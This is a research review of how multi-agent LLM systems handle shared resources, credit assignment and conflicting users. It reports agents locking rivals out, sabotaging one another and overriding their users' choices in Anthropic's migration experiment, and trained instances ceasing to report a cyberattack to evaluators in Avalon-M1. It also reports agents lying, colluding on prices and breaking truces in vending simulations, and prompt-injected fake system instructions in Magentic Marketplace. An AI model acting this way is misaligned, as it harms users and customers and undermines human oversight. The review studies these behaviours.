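Experiments on shared natural resources pose a similar problem with simpler choices. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, which includes a fishing scenario where five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents choose their catches in private and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the group can safely catch 50 tons a month. The lake collapses if fewer than 5 tons remain. A run lasts 12 months, and GPT-4o, the best of the 15 models tested, reached the end in only about half of its runs.

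A selfish agent does not always gain by overfishing. Suppose one agent catches 11 tons from a full lake instead of 10, so that the lake refills only to 98. If the group restores the lake by catching 2 tons less the next month, the agent's share of that cut is 0.4 tons. This leaves the agent with a net gain of 0.6 tons, while the group as a whole loses 1 ton. But if everybody keeps catching 10 tons, the shortfall doubles each month and the lake is empty in the seventh. The agent then loses far more than the extra ton it caught.

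Piatti and colleagues traced most failures to poor foresight. When they asked models in isolation how much to catch, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Among the four best-performing models, removing the conversations increased overuse by 22%.

Adding one sentence to the agents' memory, without changing the rewards, extended survival by four months on average. The sentence was inspired by the moral question "What if everybody does that?" and warned that stocks would fall if everyone took more than a certain amount. Since it stated the amount, the improvement may have come from the arithmetic as much as from the moral reasoning.

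Yuan and colleagues also improved results without changing the rewards. When agents in GovSim could not exchange messages, their total catch was 207 if they tried to predict one another and 400 if they were given the division-of-labour prompt that had worked for the coloured balls.

Such remedies work only if the resource can support everyone. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, reran the fishery with eight newer models and set each of the five agents' needs at 7 units of fish per round. When the lake could supply 50 units, groups completed 12 rounds with nobody starving in 52.5% of runs. When agents could also write and vote on binding rules, the rate was 75%, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

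When the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units, the success rates were 0% without rules and 2.5% with them. Four agents could have lived on 28 units, but removing the fifth would have improved the total at that agent's expense, as when Ben is asked to give up his Monday job. Agents often proposed laws that removed a member, but across all conditions they passed only 1.6% of those whose preview named the member to be removed. A starting reserve of 100 units, which the group could use to compensate members, raised success under scarcity to 27.5%, usually with all five agents still present.

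The balance of power among the agents may matter too. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents with equal power kept a similar resource near its capacity, but the resource collapsed earlier and more often as their power became more unequal.

### When overuse counts as a coordination failure

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, gave four copies of one model a shared energy reserve. Each copy's goal was to maintain its own electricity service for as long as the run lasted. The copies could see the reserve's level but couldn't exchange messages or see one another's past choices. If the reserve contains *S* units and can hold *K*, it gains

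$$rS\left(1 - \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

per round, which is greatest when the reserve is half full. The copies needed 11 units per round from the reserve, and the researchers varied the refill rate *r*.

Copies of GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve when its maximum refill was at least 11 units per round. When the maximum was 9.2, the copies emptied or nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. They could have avoided this by reducing flexible demand or contributing spare daytime energy. Over 90% of the resulting shortfall in service came in the second half of the run, so the copies harmed their own later service.

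Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this a coordination failure, meaning that independent choices caused an avoidable harm. That definition would also cover two agents who defect in a prisoner's dilemma. This report uses the term more narrowly, so the failure counts as one of coordination only if preserving the reserve is an equilibrium for agents that care about their own service.

Whether self-interested agents preserve the reserve depends on how much they care about the future. The researchers calculated what such agents would do if each round's service counted for a fraction *γ* of the previous round's. At *γ* = 0.95, they preserve the reserve. At *γ* = 0.90, the situation resembles a social dilemma, because self-interested agents drain the reserve about as badly as the models did, while a planner acting for the whole group would still preserve it.

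One can also read *γ* as the chance of another round. An agent with *γ* = 0.95 expects 20 rounds in all, and one with *γ* = 0.90 expects 10. The runs lasted 24 rounds, but the agents did not know this. Draining the reserve may have been in their own interest if they expected a short run, but it was a mistake if they expected a long one.

The remedy depends on why copies overdraw the reserve. Copies that misunderstand how it refills may need only a better forecast or more time to think. Impatient copies would still gain by overdrawing it even with a perfect forecast, so they would need an enforced limit, such as a quota. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's average shortfall from 46% to 10%, measured against the level at which the reserve refills fastest, but brought no improvement for GPT or Grok.

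Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that limited planning, a poor understanding of the reserve or a failure to coordinate could each have produced these results. Their equilibrium is also approximate. They considered only agents that follow the same fixed policy throughout, and they counted the equilibrium as stable if the best deviation they found gained no more than about 5%.

### Hundreds of agents that do as they are told

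Agents can also overuse a shared resource because their users have told them to act selfishly. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rate-limited API shared by many users' assistants in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write either selfish or collective strategies for three games. Each model then turned its strategies into programs. Groups of up to 256 programs played for 20 rounds. The programs could not exchange messages and received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round.

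In the public goods game, the group's contributions double and everyone shares them equally. A contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. Because a contributor always gets back less than it gives, this is a social dilemma in Dawes's sense. The collective-risk game is not, because everyone benefits once half the group contributes, and an agent whose contribution would decide the outcome does better by contributing. In the third game, each player takes one of two amounts from a shared stock, which shrinks if too many take the larger amount.

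Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of users with higher scores. Welfare in the table runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective instructions, groups of 4 | Collective instructions, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
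| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared stock | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In large groups, users with selfish agents usually scored higher than the others in their group, so more users copied them and everyone's results got worse. In small groups, chance sometimes put several cooperative agents together. Willis and colleagues think these groups did well enough for other users to copy them.

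The idle agents in the token-budget teams often failed to do what their users wanted. The programs in the simulation mostly followed their instructions, and the large groups did badly because so many users had chosen selfish programs. The simulation leaves out messages, and its users choose assistants only by score. Its results vary with how strongly users favour higher scores, but larger groups were at greater risk at every strength the researchers tried.

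## Credit and rewards given to individual agents

If a company gives each of its ten bug-fixing instances a separate score to maximise, it can change the game between them and turn teammates into rivals, even though the company's own interests have not changed.

### Dividing the team's result

Suppose each instance's score is an equal share of the value the team produces, minus the cost of the tokens the instance uses. If a contribution is worth 10 to the team and uses tokens that cost 4, the company gains 6 from it. In a team of two, the contributing instance's share is 5, so contributing raises its score by 1. In a team of five, its share is only 2, so contributing lowers its score by 2.

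If all five instances contribute, each scores 50/5 − 4 = 6. An instance that stops while the others continue scores 40/5 = 8, but if all five stop, each scores 0. This is a social dilemma in Dawes's sense. It arises once the team has three members, because each instance then gets back only 3.3 of the 10 points its contribution adds, less than the 4 points deducted for contributing.

The dilemma arises only when all the agents share the gain from a contribution but the contributor alone bears its token cost. If the company also divided token costs equally, each contribution would raise every agent's score by 6/5, and no agent would have a reason not to contribute.

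Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*, set out the standard assumptions: a manager sees only the team's total output, so pay can depend only on that total, and the shares must add up to exactly the output. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that no way of dividing the output then prevents free-riding. In the team of five, one shirker reduces the output from 50 to 40. To deter every agent from shirking, each agent's share would have to fall by at least 4 when anyone shirks. The five shares together would have to fall by at least 20, but the output falls by only 10.

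Holmstrom's remedy is a principal who does not always pay out exactly what the team produces. For example, the company could give each agent 10 if the output reaches 50 and nothing otherwise. An agent that shirks then saves 4 but loses 10. But if nobody else contributes, a lone contributor loses 4 and gets nothing, so the agents are in a stag hunt and must trust one another. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, adds that such schemes do not generally work when agents dislike risk.

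Unlike money, points for AI agents are unlimited, so a developer can give each of the five agents the whole team's result, including costs, instead of a fifth of it. All five agents then rank the outcomes identically, as they did before they were scored.

### Credit by rank

Ranking the agents gives them even less reason to cooperate. If the instance that fixes more bugs gets 1 point and the other gets 0, the points always add up to 1, so the game is a pure conflict. Helping the other instance can only hurt the helper's rank, and hiding a useful discovery can improve it. If both instances double their output, the company benefits greatly, but their scores stay the same.

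With prizes of 3, 2 and 1 for three agents, the total is always 6. Two agents can then gain together at the expense of the third, for instance by approving each other's code and rejecting the third agent's.

### The difference reward

A *difference reward* pays an agent for what the team would have lost without it. If *G* is the team's result, agent *i* receives

$$D_i = G(\text{all}) - G(\text{all without } i).$$

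The agent cannot affect the second term, which is the result for the team without it, so any action that raises its own reward raises the team's result by the same amount. In the team of five, *G* is 50 − 20 = 30 when everyone contributes and 40 − 16 = 24 without one agent. Each agent gets the difference, 6, and would get 6 in a team of any size.

The reward also discourages duplicated work. If two instances fix the same bug, the company gets 10 − 8 = 2, but it would have got 6 if only one had fixed it. Each instance therefore receives 2 − 6 = −4, a penalty equal to the wasted effort. If one continues, the other does better by dropping out.

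Difference rewards can also speed up learning. In a large team, most changes in the team's result come from other agents' actions. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* explains that an agent's difference reward removes much of this noise by comparing the actual result with the result when that agent's action is held fixed.

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) compared ways of rewarding eight simulated fire crews and aircraft. They were trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program attempts a task, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. The score measured how much of the map burned and for how long. It was 26.6% when all eight agents shared the team's reward and 20.9% with difference rewards. Rewarding each agent for treating ground near the fire did worse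 than difference rewards in all eight paired runs, so individual feedback alone was not enough.

The main drawback is the computation needed to find out what would have happened without each agent. It takes one extra simulation per agent and a simulator that can return to an earlier moment. These alternatives are easier to simulate for teams of language models, because their state is largely the text they have written. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) proposes running the alternatives from the saved text instead of estimating them. This would not work for a team that has already sent emails or changed a live database.

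Estimates of an action's credit can be badly wrong. Moghaddasi trained programs to predict the team's result and used their predictions to assign credit. Four of the programs explained about 90% of the variation in results, but the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured by replaying the fire.

Even an exact difference reward can mislead in several ways:

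- **Backups look worthless.** Leaving costs aside, two agents that fix the same bug both score zero. A manager who removed both for that reason would lose the fix.
- **Joint tasks may never start.** If a task needs three agents, the first two to arrive add nothing until the third joins. The reward gives neither of them a reason to go first.
- **"Without the agent" can be unclear.** *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) notes that the calculation needs a default action to put in the agent's place, and that choosing one can be a problem. A team without its lead might collapse, or another agent might take over.
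- **An agent may influence the comparison.** If the calculation removes an agent only halfway through a project, an agent that has kept its notes to itself will look indispensable.

*Shapley-value* credit avoids the problem with backups. Each agent's credit is the average amount it adds to the team's result, taken over every order in which the team could have assembled, and the credits always add up to that result. But this method can bring back the incentive problem. When two instances fix the same bug, whichever joins the team first adds 6 and the other adds −4, so each gets an average of 1. An instance therefore gains 1 by duplicating the other's fix, while the company loses 4. The method also requires more computation, since ten agents form 1,024 possible teams, compared with the 11 needed for difference rewards.

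### What happens when language models train in teams

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys methods for training teams of language models. Of the 84 works collected, 10 used a shared reward, 4 rewarded agents individually and 15 mixed the two with other signals. Zhang lists free-riding as a main risk of shared rewards. With individual rewards, one risk is that agents concentrate on whichever subtasks they can solve.

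"Free-riding" here can mean idleness learned in training, rather than the self-interested shirking in Holmstrom's problem. An agent that receives the full team reward and loses nothing by working has no motive to shirk. But when the team succeeds, training reinforces everything its members did, including one member's idleness.

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured each agent's influence in a pair that solved mathematics problems, with one planning and the other carrying out the steps. Both agents ran on the same weights and shared one reward. The researchers blocked the model from reading a given message and recorded how much its next message changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. After training, the second agent often just summarised or copied the planner, and the pair's score on the MATH500 test fell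 from 75.0 to 74.4. A prompt that discouraged trivial answers raised it to 75.6.

Much of the laziness arose because the training formula averaged over the number of turns in a conversation, so each turn in a short success counted for more than each turn in a long one. Conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter, so training favoured them. Removing the averaging reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it. This explanation does not require the agent to have wanted to save effort, even though it looked like a free-rider.

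Difference rewards have had modest success with language models. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a "Thinker" that wrote notes and a "Solver" that gave the answer. The Thinker's credit depended on how much better the Solver did with the notes than without them. Removing the Solver would have left no answer, so the Solver's reward combined the team's result with its solo result.

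With one training algorithm, this method beat a shared reward on MATH500 for all four models, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. Results on other tests were mixed. On one set of competition problems, the score rose from 25% to 35% for one model and fell from 57.5% to 45% for another. The method also used more computation than the shared reward, so the comparison somewhat favours it.

Individual credit may matter more when agents have to agree. In *COSAC* (2026), four small models answered science questions in sequence. When the reward depended on reaching a correct consensus, estimating each agent's credit gave a final reward of 0.910, compared with 0.838 for a method that trained the agents as a group. When the reward depended on individual correctness, the group method scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error. The test used only ten questions.

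Some developers avoid the problem by training only one member of the team. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model that directs many copies working in parallel. Its developers trained only the lead agent and left the helpers frozen, partly because it was unclear which agent deserved credit for a result. Early in training, the lead also earned extra reward for working in parallel. Zhang's survey explains that such a bonus gives the lead an incentive to start helpers that do nothing useful, and that Kimi's developers gradually reduced it to zero.

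### Nine copies with one reward

In *Avalon-M1*, up to nine instances of one model worked as a team of a chief executive and specialists. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained every member on the team's result, without estimating each member's contribution. They compared each team's result with those of 15 other attempts at the same task, so teammates did not compete with one another.

The instances offered one another help more often as training went on, with the measured rate rising from 10% early in training towards 60% near the end. They also attributed work to teammates more often. Zarov and colleagues used attribution to gauge how closely agents followed what others were doing, so the increase may reflect better record-keeping rather than generosity.

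Helpfulness at work did not carry over to every game. In a public goods game, where each instance had a private payoff, the instances contributed an average of 81% of what they had at step 100 of training, but only 31% at step 150. Contributions ended at about half, roughly the same as at step 50. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

Training seems to have made the instances more cautious about relying on others, which explains the decline better than greed does. In a stag hunt, where nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator, the share of instances choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%. In their reasoning, the instances mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often, but they did not use more openly self-interested language. Zarov and colleagues had no matching model trained on individual rewards, so they can't tell whether the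 shared reward caused the change.

A shared reward may also make instances less likely to report problems to people outside their team. In a simulated test, the instances consistently refused when other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack. But the share of runs in which any of them told the human evaluators fell from 77% at step 50 to zero by the end of training. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded reporting to outsiders, though they did not test that explanation.

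### Warnings about rewarding contributions

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026), Anderson argues that rewarding agents for their apparent contribution invites free-riding, deceptive claims of credit, and attempts to hide work so that others can't take it over. For example, if a team of research agents can see one another's code changes and training rewards whoever contributes most, the agents might learn to make their changes hard to follow. Anderson also doubts that having a second model watch for such behaviour would solve the problem, because agents that benefit from it would learn to do it more subtly.

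This is a prediction based on incentives, and Anderson does not describe a case in which it happened. The risk is greatest where the scorer relies on what agents write. In one method described in *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a language model reads the team's conversation and judges each agent's contribution, so an agent could get more credit by describing its own work persuasively.

Li and colleagues tried a scheme in which the Thinker and Solver graded themselves and each other. An agent with a higher grade got a small bonus if the answer was right and a small extra penalty if it was wrong. Inflating its own grade therefore benefited an agent only when the team was likely to answer correctly. Most of the reward still depended on whether the answer was correct.

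Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending businesses, provides more direct evidence that training can produce rivalry between agents that compete for profit. Claude models in the simulation lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and that the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out of the training of Claude Opus 4.8. These agents were competitors from the start, so the case doesn't show that teammates would behave the same way.

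### Does a deployed instance care about credit?

An instance fixing bugs for a company does not normally receive a training reward. If a colleague takes credit for one of its fixes, the instance loses nothing it was instructed to pursue. By the deviation test, credit matters only if the instructions make it a goal or training has left the model with a lasting concern for it.

Agents may have a lasting concern with their own scores, because they sometimes act as rivals without any reason to, as o3 did when it withheld information in the experiment by Yadav and colleagues. But behaviour that looks like score-chasing can have other causes. When Cursor's agents avoided difficult tasks, Lin blamed a lack of clear responsibility.

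An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving the same team the same tasks under three conditions. In the first, nobody mentions credit. In the second, the agents can see a table of who has done what, but it has no consequences. In the third, each agent is told to finish at the top of the table. The researchers would compare the agents' claims with the history of the code and count how often they withheld useful findings. If the table alone made agents claim more credit or share less, training would be the likely source of the rivalry. If only the instruction did, a company could keep records of who did what for its own use and avoid the problem by not making credit a goal.

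## Agents acting for users who want opposite things

A company whose instances compete for credit can make them teammates again by changing how it scores them. No scoring rule can do that for users who want things that cannot all happen. (The developers in ParallACT were not in this position, since one piece of code could satisfy both, and users who share a budget can often be partly satisfied.)

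Users can be opposed in different ways. They may give incompatible instructions about the same thing, as when one wants a program written in Rust and another wants it in Go. They may both gain from a trade but disagree about the price. Or one user may gain only what the other loses, which is pure conflict.

### One program, two languages

Suppose Ana tells her agent to rewrite a program in Rust, and Ben tells his agent to rewrite the same program in Go. A working program is worth 5 to the user who asked for its language and 1 to the other. If the agents keep overwriting each other's work, both users get 0. Each agent can keep working, or it can pause and ask the users to decide. If both pause, the users are equally likely to settle on either language, so each user can expect (5 + 1)/2 = 3.

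| | Ben's agent pauses | Ben's agent presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Ana's agent presses on** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

This game is chicken. Both agents pausing is not an equilibrium, because an agent that presses on alone gets 5 instead of 3. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent presses on with probability 2/3, and they fight 44% of the time. If two copies were certain to make the same choice, they would do better to pause.

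The table assumes that each agent knows about the other. An agent that doesn't know has to guess why its work keeps disappearing. Suppose it thinks there is a chance *f* that the cause is a faulty or hostile program. In that case, fighting yields 5, because the agent can remove the program and finish the job. Otherwise the cause is another user's agent that will never give way, and fighting yields 0. If pausing yields 1 in both cases, fighting is better on average whenever 5*f* > 1, which means whenever *f* is above 20%.

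Once the agents have told each other their instructions, neither has reason to suspect that it is dealing with a fault or an intruder. But knowing the instructions doesn't settle which agent gives way. Claims about which user cares more won't settle it either, because both agents have a reason to exaggerate.

### Anthropic's migration experiment

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a version with three agents. Three instances of one Claude model each had a virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine held a Python *backend*, the part of an application that runs on a server. One instance had instructions to move the backend to Rust, another to Go, and the third to TypeScript. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, watched each for four hours, and sorted them by how the conflict ended.

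| Ending | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Truce | All the agents agree to a resolution, by standing down or in some other way |
| Force | One agent locks the others out |
| Passivity | All but one of the agents refuse to take part |
| Not settled | The conflict is still going on when time runs out |

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unresolved, with dozens unresolved for each model. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours.

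Every model quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The instances then sabotaged one another by shutting down rival programs, blocking accounts and disguising their own software. Truces came when agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They apologised, removed the harmful code and asked for a person to step in. This fits the hidden-information account, in which agents fight partly because they misunderstand why they are being obstructed.

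However, missing information cannot explain all of the force. One Mythos Preview instance considered cutting off the others' access even though it noted this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". Mythos models often locked the other agents out first and made peace afterwards. Anthropic counted these episodes as truces if the agents reversed the lockout, so the 98% reflects how episodes ended rather than how peaceful they were. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can resort to force sooner.

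The experiment can't show how often such fights happen in ordinary use. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the results, points out that the researchers deliberately assigned contradictory tasks and gave every agent full administrator rights. Anthropic says a behaviour it saw in real deployment inspired the test, but gives no details. Without administrator rights, the agents would have had fewer ways to lock one another out, but their instructions would still have clashed.

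### Whether the truce served the users

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the dispute by comparing how well the application performed in each language, and the losers handed the backend to the winner. In one case, the Rust agent proposed such a contest because it expected Rust to win. It looked for measures that the others would accept as neutral and warned itself not to be seen "as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded politely and gave up on what their users had asked for.

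The commentary's claim that the truce succeeded while the delegation failed for two of the three users is too harsh in one respect. One backend cannot be in three languages at once, so at least two of the instructions had to fail however the dispute ended. On the scale used for Ana and Ben, the losing users also did better from a working backend in the wrong language, worth 1, than they would have from an endless fight, worth 0.

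The stronger complaint is that the agents made a choice that belonged to their users. A user may have asked for Go because their staff know it, which a performance test doesn't measure. If the users had drawn lots, each would have had an expected payoff of (5 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 2.3. An agent that accepts a contest its rival is almost sure to win gives that up for an almost certain 1. A loyal agent should have preferred to ask its user.

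In a truce where the agents stop fighting and call in a person, the users still decide. Anthropic's category includes both kinds of truce, so the 98% doesn't show how often users got to decide. The agents could also have built three versions on separate branches and left the running backend alone until somebody chose one. That would have used more tokens, but no user would have lost anything in the meantime.

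The answer changes if one company employs all three users. The company may not care which language is chosen, and a contest might get it the fastest backend without a meeting. From the company's point of view, the agents were on one team but had contradictory instructions, like the retailer's inventory and cash-flow agents.

The commentary recommends rules that agents can't rewrite, including limits on permissions, conditions that force them to stop, and a check, by someone other than the agents, that the result is what the user wanted. Training alone may not be enough, because its two aims conflict. Anderson wants agents that keep to their assigned goal when a group pursues a different one, but not so firmly that they take extreme action or resist correction. Agents in the contest arguably failed in both ways, since the losers yielded too readily and others held to their goals so firmly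 that they locked out their rivals.

### Bargaining over a surplus

A buyer and a seller have more in common than Ana and Ben, because both can gain from a trade. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded employees' belongings. One agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and in another run an agent using a weaker model sold it to the same buyer for $38. Suppose the seller would have accepted anything above $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $70. The *bargaining range* is then $30 to $70, and the surplus to divide is $40.

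| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sale at $38 | $8 | $32 |
| Sale at $65 | $35 | $5 |
| No sale | 0 | 0 |

The buyer's and seller's agents both want a sale, but each extra dollar on the price moves a dollar from the buyer to the seller. If both agents expect a price of $50 and will refuse anything worse, neither gains by holding out for a better price. The same is true of any other price both users would accept, so bargaining resembles a battle of the sexes game with many possible agreements.

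Messages can show that a sale is possible, and an accepted offer binds both sides, unlike cheap talk. But messages can't reliably reveal each side's limit, the lowest price the seller would accept or the highest the buyer would pay. Sellers gain by overstating their limit and buyers by understating theirs, so some good trades fail. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if both limits are private and their possible ranges overlap, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. If each limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, even the best procedure misses all trades with a surplus below $25 and loses about 16% of the possible gains.

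When both limits are known and delay is costly, the split depends on patience. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the two sides take turns making offers, and a dollar one round later is worth only a fraction *δ* of a dollar now. Let *x* be the share that goes to whoever is making the offer. The other side accepts only if its share is at least what it would get by waiting one round and making its own offer:

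$$1 - x = \delta x, \quad \text{which gives} \quad x = \frac{1}{1+\delta}.$$

When both sides have *δ* = 0.9, the side that makes the first offer gets 53%. If the other side is less patient, with *δ* = 0.8, the first side gets 71%.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller negotiated a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knew how strong demand would be. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time, but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. Under the paper's assumed delay costs, the extra rounds wasted 21% to 34% of the best possible surplus. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

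Copies of one model sometimes split the surplus unevenly. When the buyer and seller ran the same model, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. The two copies had the same weights but different roles and information. A firm therefore can't assume it will get fair terms just because its trading partner uses the same model.

### Markets with an agent on each side

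Project Deal took place in December 2025 with 69 Anthropic employees, who each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, and their agents then traded on the company's Slack without consulting them again. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and carried out the deals from one run. In that run the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

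In two of the runs, including the real one, all the agents used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus. The *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of Opus instead of Haiku | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
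| Deals per user | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |

The price effects are large relative to the median price of $12. They are also transfers, because the better-represented user's gain on a given item came at the other user's expense. Each of the extra deals, by contrast, presumably benefited both sides. Some of the price advantage may have come from finding better opportunities, because the researchers did not assign deals at random.

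The users with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, users rated deals by Haiku at 4.06 and deals by Opus at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales.

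A stronger model does not always get the better share. Liang and Xu found that it did when both sides used models from the same company, but Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to other companies' strongest models. Instructions can also matter more than they did in Project Deal. In Liang and Xu's study, the level of patience that the prompts gave each side explained 90% of the variation in the split that the study's design produced.

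Agents can also waste the surplus through poor choices. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent. An order was worth twice its average price to a customer if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. When a perfect search gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Results were worse with ordinary keyword search, and worse still with longer lists of options. Going from 3 search results to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

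The customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A business in such a market gains more from a faster agent than from better food or lower prices, but if all businesses speed up, none gains. The researchers blame the customers' losses on the agents' mistakes, not on conflicting incentives between agent and user.

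Differences between the models mattered because businesses could lie in their descriptions. Some invented awards or included fake system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts, while GPT-4o and two small open-weight models often sent every payment to a business that used fake instructions. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to current agents.

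### Pure conflict

Once a sale is certain, only the price is left to settle, and the users' interests are completely opposed. In other conflicts, the users share no interests from the start. For example, two users may have their agents play each other in an online game, where one agent attacks one of two gates and the other defends one.

| | Defend north | Defend south |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack north** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
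| **Attack south** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

This is matching pennies again, so each agent does best to choose a gate at random. The defender should ignore the message "I will attack north", because if the defender believed it, the attacker would go south.

Copies of one model may be predictable to each other. A defender could predict an identical attacker by working out what it would do in the attacker's place, and the attacker would then lose every time. The attacker can protect itself by choosing its move with a random number that it keeps secret from the defender. In the coordination games, by contrast, a rule shared by all the copies helped them.

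Few disputes between users are purely zero-sum in practice. If two agents argue over a fixed refund of $100 and each hour of argument costs both users money, both users benefit from a quick settlement. The agents can then use messages to settle sooner, although no division of the refund will be both users' first choice.

### Agreements that harm people outside the game

Agents for rival sellers can also reach an agreement that benefits all the sellers at their customers' expense. Suppose two sellers each pay $10 per item, and 100 customers will each buy one item from the cheaper seller if it charges at most $20. If the prices are equal, the sellers share the customers.

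| | B charges $20 | B charges $19 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $20** | 500, 500 | 0, 900 |
| **A charges $19** | 900, 0 | 450, 450 |

The sellers face a social dilemma, because each earns more by undercutting, whatever the other does. If they keep undercutting by a dollar at a time, the price falls to $11 and each earns $50. The customers then pay $1,100 in total instead of $2,000. If the sellers instead agree to charge $20 and keep to it, $900 moves from customers to sellers. If the higher price stops some customers from buying, the customers lose more than the sellers gain.

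The sellers' agents in Anthropic's pricing experiment faced this kind of dilemma repeatedly. They colluded through a private channel, or through a public listings board when they had no private channel. In the first round, one agent used the private channel to warn that a price war would hurt everyone and propose dividing the market.

Repetition and visible records, which help agents cooperate in other dilemmas, also help sellers collude. In the example above, if one undercut ends the agreement for good, charging $20 is an equilibrium for two sellers when the chance of another round is above 47%, and for eight sellers when it is above 87%. A public board lets each seller see whether the others have kept their prices up, so sellers could still collude if private messages were banned.

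The wording of a seller's instructions affects the prices its agent sets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), which *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer compared a prompt stressing long-run profit with one mentioning that lower prices can increase sales. Neither prompt told the agents to collude, but both led to prices above the competitive level. The long-run prompt raised prices more, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge. Agents given that prompt already understood that lower prices could increase sales, so mentioning this in the other prompt seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to.

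*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that language-model agents can keep prices high even when goods are identical and the cheapest seller takes the whole market. Standard learning algorithms usually compete prices down in that setting. Whether the language-model agents kept prices high depended on how sellers deployed them and on their competitors.

Agreements on price can also break down, because they aren't binding and each seller can gain by undercutting the others. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces,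 GPT two and Kimi one. Opus 5 also noted that price-fixing could break American competition law, but later proposed price floors anyway. When a seller undercuts an agreed price, the other sellers are hurt but customers pay less.

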